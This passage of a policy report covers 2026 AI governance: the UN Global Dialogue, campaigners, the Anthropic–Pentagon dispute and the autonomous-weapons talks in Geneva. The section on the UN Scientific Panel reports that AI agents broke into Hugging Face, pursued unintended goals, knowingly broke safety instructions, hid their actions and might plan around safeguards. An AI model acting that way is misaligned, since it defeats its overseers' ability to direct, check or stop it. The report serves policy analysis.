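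Governments accepted the subjects that campaigners raised more readily than the obligations they proposed. Child protection is the best example. CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* sets out ten recommendations from a joint statement that more than 100 organisations published in the week of the Dialogue. The statement's main principle was that AI should not reach children unless its makers had designed it to respect children's rights and independent experts had found it safe. Companies would have to prove this before putting a product on the market.

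At the Dialogue, states and UN agencies launched a Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, and Guterres announced a child safety pledge. He said that "no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI", according to UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026). In *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*, the campaign group 5Rights linked the coalition to a joint campaign it had led.

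That claim is plausible but difficult to confirm. Governments can't usually set up a coalition in a few days, so a statement issued that week came too late to be the cause, though earlier lobbying may have helped. Governments had other reasons to act. The G7, which France chaired in 2026, made similar commitments that summer on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated abuse material, as Brookings describes. The harm was visible, almost nobody defends it in public, and a government can support child safety without siding with Washington or Beijing. The campaigners didn't get the rule that companies must prove their products safe first, which would have cost the industry most.

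Red lines stalled at the Dialogue even though campaigners had asked for them early. The Global South Alliance's submission of 30 April, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), called agreed definitions of red lines "a critical outcome". Proposals on labour and corporate power also made little progress. In *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the alliance asked for strong labour protections and ways to hold large technology companies to account. Jobs came up repeatedly at the side events, but mostly in discussions of retraining and education.

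Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, complain that speakers seldom said who was responsible for the harms they described, and that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The military exemption explains the absence of warfare, but not of domestic surveillance.

Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reported that many governments put capacity-building first in their written submissions to the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) argues that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments. This theme also suits companies best,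 as it did in New Delhi.

The United States stayed away from the Dialogue, which limits what any agreement there could achieve on frontier AI. Its absence may also have made agreement easier among those who came.

The next Dialogue may be harder for campaigners. The co-chairs wrote the 2026 summary themselves, so they could include a point that some governments disliked. In 2027 their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also consult governments to find common understandings. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Text that governments agree on will carry more weight, but any government that objects to a reference to human rights or red lines will have a better chance of getting that reference removed.

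### The Scientific Panel and its first brief

The scientists had a more direct route to governments. Guterres chose the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Not all of the members are scientists. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes the members as experts from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community.

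The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it at the Dialogue. Its first brief on a single subject came out on 21 September and examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long expected this to happen under three conditions, which had now come together outside a laboratory: an AI system with a misaligned goal (one its developers didn't intend), the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it to do so.

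The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would not solve that problem, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

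Two days later Bengio briefed the Security Council. France was already organising the meeting, so the Panel's brief can't have caused it. But the brief gave ministers an account of the incident from a source other than OpenAI or a competitor. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, which supported France's case that the Council should discuss it. Because governments had appointed the people who wrote it, the brief could shape the agenda in a way that few campaign groups could.

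In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel drew the wrong lesson by treating a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglecting legal liability. They also object to the choice of incident and call the Panel opaque.

They have a point about emphasis, although the Panel did mention the neglected security. Both explanations can be true, because a company can be careless with an agent that also has a goal nobody intended. But they lead to different agreements. If the main problem is how developers train agents, governments need common tests, research and perhaps limits on development. If it is corporate negligence, governments could do a lot by making companies pay for the damage. Frontier labs would have a large part in designing the tests, but they would be the defendants in a liability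 case.

The scientists' influence shouldn't count as a victory for campaigners. The Panel can't recommend policies under its mandate, and its members can reach conclusions inconvenient to a campaign. Governments that distrust NGOs may still accept a fact from a panel they appointed. Counting scientists and campaigners together would make civil society look stronger than it was, because Bengio had a place at the Council meeting but no campaign organisation briefed it.

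The separation isn't perfect, since Bengio signed both of the 2025 appeals and Ressa signed the one on red lines. They can hold strong opinions and still report evidence accurately, but a government that wants to dismiss the Panel could cite those signatures.

### Courts, legislatures and voters

Campaigners can also try to change what their own governments will accept, or what companies must do at home. This takes longer to affect diplomacy, but it can produce binding rules.

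In the United States, campaigners have been most effective at the state level. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode, a campaign group founded by students, co-sponsored the second. Wiener and Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, also signed the call for red lines. Senate Bill 53 left out some of the first bill's strongest requirements, including that developers be able to shut a model down completely, but it gave the campaigners and academics a law, which none of the summits produced.

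Civil society groups have also helped to stop a US measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. Children's groups had opposed it, but so had governors and attorneys general from both parties, who didn't want to lose their powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

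State laws make some international rules easier for companies to accept, even though states can't decide what American diplomats negotiate. A lab that must already report serious incidents to California has less reason to resist reporting them under an international agreement.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer rights group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

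The groups have a difficult case. Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is challenging. But a judge would also have to decide that predictions of disaster justify stopping a whole line of research, and an order from a California court would not bind developers in China.

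The lawsuit could matter even if it fails. Campaigners for the tobacco treaty used documents that lawsuits had forced into the open. If this case survives long enough for the groups to demand documents, they might learn what the labs knew about their models' behaviour. Three weeks after the filing, the case had had no visible effect on diplomacy.

Public opinion favours the campaigners, at least on the general question. In October 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Reuters/Ipsos poll from September had a similar result. A year earlier, 80% of adults had told Gallup that the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. In the Future of Life Institute's poll for its superintelligence campaign, only 5% supported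 fast development with little regulation, though a poll commissioned by a campaign deserves more caution than the others.

These figures show what people prefer, but not how much they care about the issue compared with prices or jobs. They also come from one country. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Campaigners who want an international agreement can't assume that voters elsewhere are pressing for the same thing.

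Polls seem to have had more influence on whether the US government acted than on what it did. Public worry probably helped bring about the White House Accord, but under the accord the companies that most Americans doubted stayed in charge.

### Two ideas of what is wrong with AI

Civil society has no single position on AI. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute mainly fear that AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. Many groups in the Global South Alliance, and digital rights groups elsewhere, worry more about surveillance, discrimination, worker exploitation, and a few companies' control over the technology.

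People concerned with catastrophe and rights groups disagree about whom to trust as well as about which harms are worst. Those concerned with catastrophe often need help from the labs, which have the models and much of the technical evidence. They may welcome a company's safety framework or an executive's call for a slowdown. Many rights groups think the same executive is changing the subject from harm the company is already causing. Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the Scientific Panel belongs to the rights groups' tradition.

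The groups also mean different things by "red line". The five coalitions in Geneva would start from human rights law and prohibit whatever can't be justified under it. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society also consider dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission, which could justify stopping the model before it has violated anyone's rights. A rights lawyer and a machine learning researcher might sign the same demand and then disagree about most of the text of an agreement.

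But the two sides agree on a lot. Both lists include social scoring, mass surveillance, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The two sides also share a concern for child safety. Beeban Kidron, who founded 5Rights, and several children's organisations signed the call for red lines. The demand with supporters on both sides went furthest at the UN, and that shared support probably helped.

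The split weakens civil society most when governments can choose which side to listen to. At the Security Council, France picked a subject that suited scientists and people worried about catastrophe. At the Dialogue, rights and development groups had more to say, but the United States was absent and nothing was binding. A government can satisfy one side with a meeting on loss of control and the other with a paragraph on human rights, without accepting the restrictions either side wants.

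### Do money and funders decide what these groups can do?

One objection is that civil society groups lack the money and access to compete. They do have far less money. Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee, reported raising more in 2025 than most NGOs will spend in decades, while many groups in poorer countries can't afford to send someone to Geneva. The UN lists only four organizations that paid for participants from developing countries to attend the Dialogue: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and a Slovak ministry.

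But some groups are well funded. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. It still couldn't get a government to adopt its ban. That fits Tallberg and colleagues' finding that larger staffs made no systematic difference, and the first Dialogue suggests that access isn't enough either. Campaigners had plenty of chances to speak there, but no government was willing to call a meeting and draft an agreement on red lines, as Canada and Austria did for the landmine ban.

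Another objection is that some of these groups depend on people who profit from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested early in Anthropic. Rights groups also have ties to AI companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft are members of the Global Network Initiative, which published the five coalitions' report.

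These ties give negotiators a reason to read a group's advice carefully, but negotiators can't predict the advice from the ties alone. A useful test is whether the group wants something that would hurt its funders. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit what Anthropic is trying to build, and the Global Network Initiative published a demand for binding rules on its own corporate members. Neither position seems to have been dictated by donors. More suspicion is reasonable when a group recommends tests that only the leading labs can run, or opposes a rule that would cost its donors money. The recommendation may still be right, but governments should look for agreement from someone who doesn't share the group's funder.

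## Can defence and security agencies impose their terms on AI companies?

A frontier lab can refuse to sell to the military, whereas campaigners who want limits on military AI can only try to persuade governments. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Pentagon responded by trying to cut the company off from the whole defence industry. Anthropic sued, and emails and memoranda that would normally have stayed secret became public. The dispute therefore offers unusually good evidence of how much power armed forces and AI companies have over each other.

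### The contract and the two excluded uses

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for the public. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't change or shut down a model it had delivered.

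In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

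In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. As Lin pointed out, Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

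The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected governments are responsible for military decisions, and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation takes over some of that responsibility without answering to voters. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that commanders could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Few generals would accept that arrangement. Amodei replied that Anthropic didn't want to make military decisions, but that it knew better than its customers what Claude could do safely.

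### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

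Congress created this power mainly to help the Pentagon keep hostile actors from sabotaging its computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) called using the power against a Silicon Valley company unprecedented, though arguably the best tool the Pentagon had for keeping Claude out of other contractors' products. Anthropic said publicly that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and promised to sue. It also told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

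Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. The risk is real, because nobody can fully inspect an AI model, but the government conceded that it was no greater for Claude than for other companies' models.

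Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. If he had really thought Anthropic might sabotage American forces, he would hardly have kept trying to buy from it.

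### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The government won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which covers sabotage by "an adversary" | A 2018 procurement law, which covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
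| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Struck down the wider boycott and most agencies' bans | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including when contractors supply it |

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found no law that allowed Hegseth to order a boycott by every defence contractor. But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, which nobody in the case disputed.

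In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law broadly. The definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas thought Anthropic met that definition because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly states its conditions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

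The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws define risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings do conflict over motive. Lin had the stronger evidence on why Hegseth announced a boycott on social media, since he complained there about Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. But the Pentagon would probably have dropped Anthropic even if Amodei had said nothing in public, because it wanted a contract term he wouldn't accept.

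On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

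*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the president or his officials in three major cases since 2018.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves the right to restrict lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but a poor one for the ban Hegseth had announced, which would have stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

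### What rival companies agreed to

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that "many other vendors" had never raised such concerns. By then the military had contracted with Google, OpenAI and xAI for the same platform. OpenAI announced a further deal within hours of Trump's order.

Under Hegseth's January instruction, all these companies' new contracts must allow any lawful use. OpenAI said its agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the published wording tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. Anthropic wanted limits that would remain even if the law became more permissive. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral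 judge, having just lost a customer to OpenAI, but the two kinds of limit do differ.

The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than to sign new contracts. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the military had stopped using Claude altogether, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. The military had planned to stop by the end of August, also according to that report, but Claude was built into several systems, including one that Palantir runs to sort and analyse intelligence.

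Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the Pentagon got models without them from other companies and could use those models for the two purposes Anthropic had excluded. Measured by preference attainment, the Pentagon did better. A single lab's refusal can delay the military by a few months, but it would take a joint refusal by all the leading labs to do much more.

### How much the contracts are worth

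The labs don't depend on the Pentagon's money. Anthropic's agreement had a $200 million ceiling and was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $33 billion in 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling in 2025. That sum hardly matters to Google, whose parent company earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October.

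The boycott was a far greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of the contract. The company told the court it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that this would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual revenue. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them. A supplier to the US Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency, switched to a competitor's model.

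The Pentagon therefore has structural power over AI companies mainly through their other customers. Many large firms do some business with the military and would give up an AI model before they gave up their military contracts. Lin's ruling removed most of this threat, at least while it stands. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the appeals ruling leaves every contractor less certain about what counts as a risk.

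Traditional defence suppliers depend much more on government contracts, and could hardly refuse terms like those Anthropic rejected. Palantir, for example, earned more than half of its revenue from governments in 2024, and in 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of the company's software and services over ten years.

### What civilian agencies can do

Three parts of the US government put pressure on frontier labs in 2026: the White House, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, which oversees trade and technology exports. Of these, only the Pentagon is a military body.

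On 2 June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for early access to new models, which is explicitly not intended to create a licensing system. The Pentagon's National Security Agency helps to lead the scheme, but the White House designed it, and it covers the release of commercial models, not their use in war.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad, but they can disrupt the whole business of a company that sells online access to a model, because its customers are in many countries. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, and the models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. No law required OpenAI to agree, but the government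 has less need to issue formal orders when it is able to force a model off the market.

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of how the companies have to behave, though a licensing law would give them published criteria and a right to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders couldn't tell how officials decided which models to hold back.

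The export order took models away from customers with no connection to the military, which the Pentagon's blacklist never did. On the evidence of 2026, civilian agencies have more power than the Pentagon over what a lab can release, but less over who supplies the armed forces.

These agencies don't always agree. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) saw this as a sign that the administration wasn't entirely united about the company. A lab in a dispute with one department can therefore seek support from another.

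### What the companies can do in return

Having **a capability that few others could offer** helped Anthropic most. In April 2026, a few weeks after the designation, the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed senior officials in several agencies. Amodei and White House officials then held talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. If so, the agency was adopting the model while another part of the defence establishment was removing Anthropic's older ones.

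This advantage lasts only while a lab has something its competitors can't offer. Claude's capabilities made it slow and inconvenient for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but the change was possible because three other companies could do enough of the same work.

Defence officials worry about **staff resistance** at AI companies. According to Axios, they suspected that Amodei's public refusal was aimed partly at engineers in rival companies, and feared that it would make future cooperation with those companies harder. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers continued to supply the Pentagon.

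Google's history suggests that staff can limit a company's military work for a while. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. By the end of that year, the Pentagon was using Google's Gemini models.

Courts protected Anthropic's wider business but not its place in the military market. Judge Lin blocked the boycott on 26 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, giving more weight to the military's needs during a war than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. A lab that challenges the military in wartime can expect judges to be reluctant to intervene.

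**Public support** is the hardest of these to measure. According to LightSource, Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US chart the day after the break with the Pentagon. This was useful publicity, but people download apps out of curiosity as well as sympathy, and there is no sign that it changed Hegseth's mind. The dispute may also have frightened some investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) lists it among the risks Anthropic had to disclose when it filed to sell shares.

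### How China and France differ

A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion encourages private firms to supply the armed forces. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2025 that many winners of Chinese military contracts for AI were fairly young companies outside the traditional state-owned arms industry. A senior American official told Reuters the same year that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. That claim needs more evidence, because the United States has reasons to present its competitors as arms of the state.

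Nobody outside China knows whether a Chinese lab has tried to exclude particular military uses. The best comparison is the technology group Alibaba, whose founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days, regulators halted a huge share sale by Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Anthropic also suffered after criticising its government, but it sued, and a judge ordered the government to stop. Alibaba had no realistic prospect of such a ruling, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

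Chinese companies still have some power, because the government needs them for economic growth and for its competition with the United States. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder to a public meeting with business leaders. But any bargaining takes place in private. Chinese law also requires developers to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before release, which already gives the government a version of the control that Washington improvised in June 2026.

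France's armed forces and its leading AI company, Mistral, have had little reason to fight in public. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its forces access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral also publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so the military could use those even if the company objected.

Mistral is the only French company that can plausibly compete with the American labs. It sells itself as Europe's independent alternative and benefits from the state's support, so both France and Mistral would lose a lot from a dispute like the one in Washington. The French government has also defended Mistral's interests in diplomacy, notably in 2023, when it argued for lighter European rules on general-purpose models. The company can therefore influence France's position without making threats. But France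 would struggle to find a domestic replacement if Mistral refused a military demand.

### Can a government promise limits that its own forces reject?

Governments can and do promise limits on their own militaries. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must prevent their armies from using poison gas, even if their generals object. A contract for "any lawful use" would make such a promise easier to carry out. If the United States accepted a treaty against some military use of AI and wrote the ban into law, the contract would no longer allow that use, and the Pentagon wouldn't have to renegotiate with any supplier.

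After blacklisting a company for refusing to support autonomous killing or mass surveillance, the US government would have trouble persuading other countries that it wanted to ban either. Hegseth's demand doesn't prove that he planned to use AI for these purposes, since armed forces often want to keep options they don't expect to use. But a foreign negotiator would reasonably ask whether the Pentagon had agreed to the American proposal. Military leaders' testimony would also strongly influence the Senate's decision on a treaty, as Kennedy knew in 1963.

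Anthropic's case also shows that military promises about AI would be hard to verify. The company couldn't see how the military used Claude, and its competitors may know just as little about how their models are used on classified systems. Other governments therefore couldn't rely on the labs to confirm that American forces were keeping their promises. Those governments would need some access to the military's computers, which defence establishments would resist far more strongly than a contract clause.

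Promises about commercial models are more credible. The export order showed that Washington can quickly make an unwilling lab withdraw a product, so it could probably enforce an agreement to test models before release or to delay dangerous ones. The White House Accord doesn't offer even that, because it is voluntary. It also omits autonomous weapons, which Mahmood (2026) criticises in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. The Commerce Department reversed the export order after 19 days, and a later defence secretary could cancel Hegseth's contract rule with a memorandum, so other countries would have reason to ask for an act of Congress before accepting limits of their own.

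## Who shapes the talks on military AI?

Governments have tried to agree on limits for military AI through the Geneva weapons convention (the CCW), the UN General Assembly and the REAIM summits. None had produced a binding rule by early December 2026. The Geneva talks have come closest. Diplomats, Red Cross lawyers and campaigners supplied many of the ideas there, and a few military powers decided how many were kept. Frontier labs were almost entirely absent.

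### What the expert group agreed

CCW states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 before they set up the group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". These elements are points that a treaty or a voluntary code might contain, and the states deliberately left open which kind of instrument it would be. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* says the group had to report by the end of 2026, and preferably finish a year earlier.

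The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as states commented. The consensus rule gives the chair considerable power, because he chooses which objections to accommodate. It gives even more power to any state that would be content with no agreement.

The group first had to agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among the states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The draft keeps the word but also covers a weapon when it only injures people or destroys objects, so "lethal" excludes very little.

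A United Nations transcript records in den Bosch's understanding of the definition, which he read out on the last day. On his reading, the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon that chooses which targets to attack within a class that officers have named, but not one used against a specific group that officers have picked, such as a particular formation. It would therefore cover a drone sent to hunt for any tank in an area, but probably not a missile fired at a known column of tanks.

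The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report includes a definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. But the report is not binding, and Türkiye put on record that it should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

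### What happened to "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British NGO, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It meant that the people using a weapon must understand what it will do, make a judgement about the particular attack, be able to step in, and answer for the result. The weapon also had to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out an operator who approves whatever the computer suggests. Stop Killer Robots adopted the phrase, and many governments began to use it in Geneva.

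The US Defense Department already had a different standard. Its November 2012 directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement differs from control because an officer may use careful judgement in launching a weapon and then have no way to stop it.

| Date | Wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
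| 2013 | "meaningful human control" | Article 36 |
| 2019 | "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction" | Guiding principles that all CCW parties accepted |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair's draft |
| March 2026 | "good faith human judgement and care" | A proposal by the United States |
| September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | The expert group's final report |

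Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American proposal failed because many delegations thought it too weak. She connects the US refusal to accept "human control" with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had come to a head a few days earlier. The two are consistent, but the US preferred "judgment" long before the dispute.

In the December draft, "human" could describe both judgement and control. In the final phrase it describes only judgement, so a government could argue that software may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch still reads the report as requiring human control, while Türkiye reads it as setting no new legal standard and not requiring "constant direct human control". Negotiators probably needed a phrase that supports both readings to reach consensus, and they will have to return to the disagreement if they ever write a treaty.

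The text lost more than an adjective. Human Rights Watch lists the changes that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on:

- The report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons.
- It covers only the laws of war, and no longer international law in general, which includes human rights law.
- It leaves out ethical considerations.
- It no longer asks that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

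The text also lost a paragraph telling states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He thought "should" would weaken existing duties, so he removed the whole paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted this but did not block the text. France later listed other omissions, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

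Article 36's original ideas of human judgement and accountability survived in some form. Its idea of control also survived, but with its meaning in doubt, and its demand for predictable and reliable technology disappeared.

The "two-tier approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest, lasted better. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, recommended this structure in 2021, and governments including France and Germany developed similar proposals. France said in September 2026 that the final report kept both tiers. But the ICRC had wanted the ban to include autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the agreed prohibitions mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon.

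### The Review Conference of November 2026

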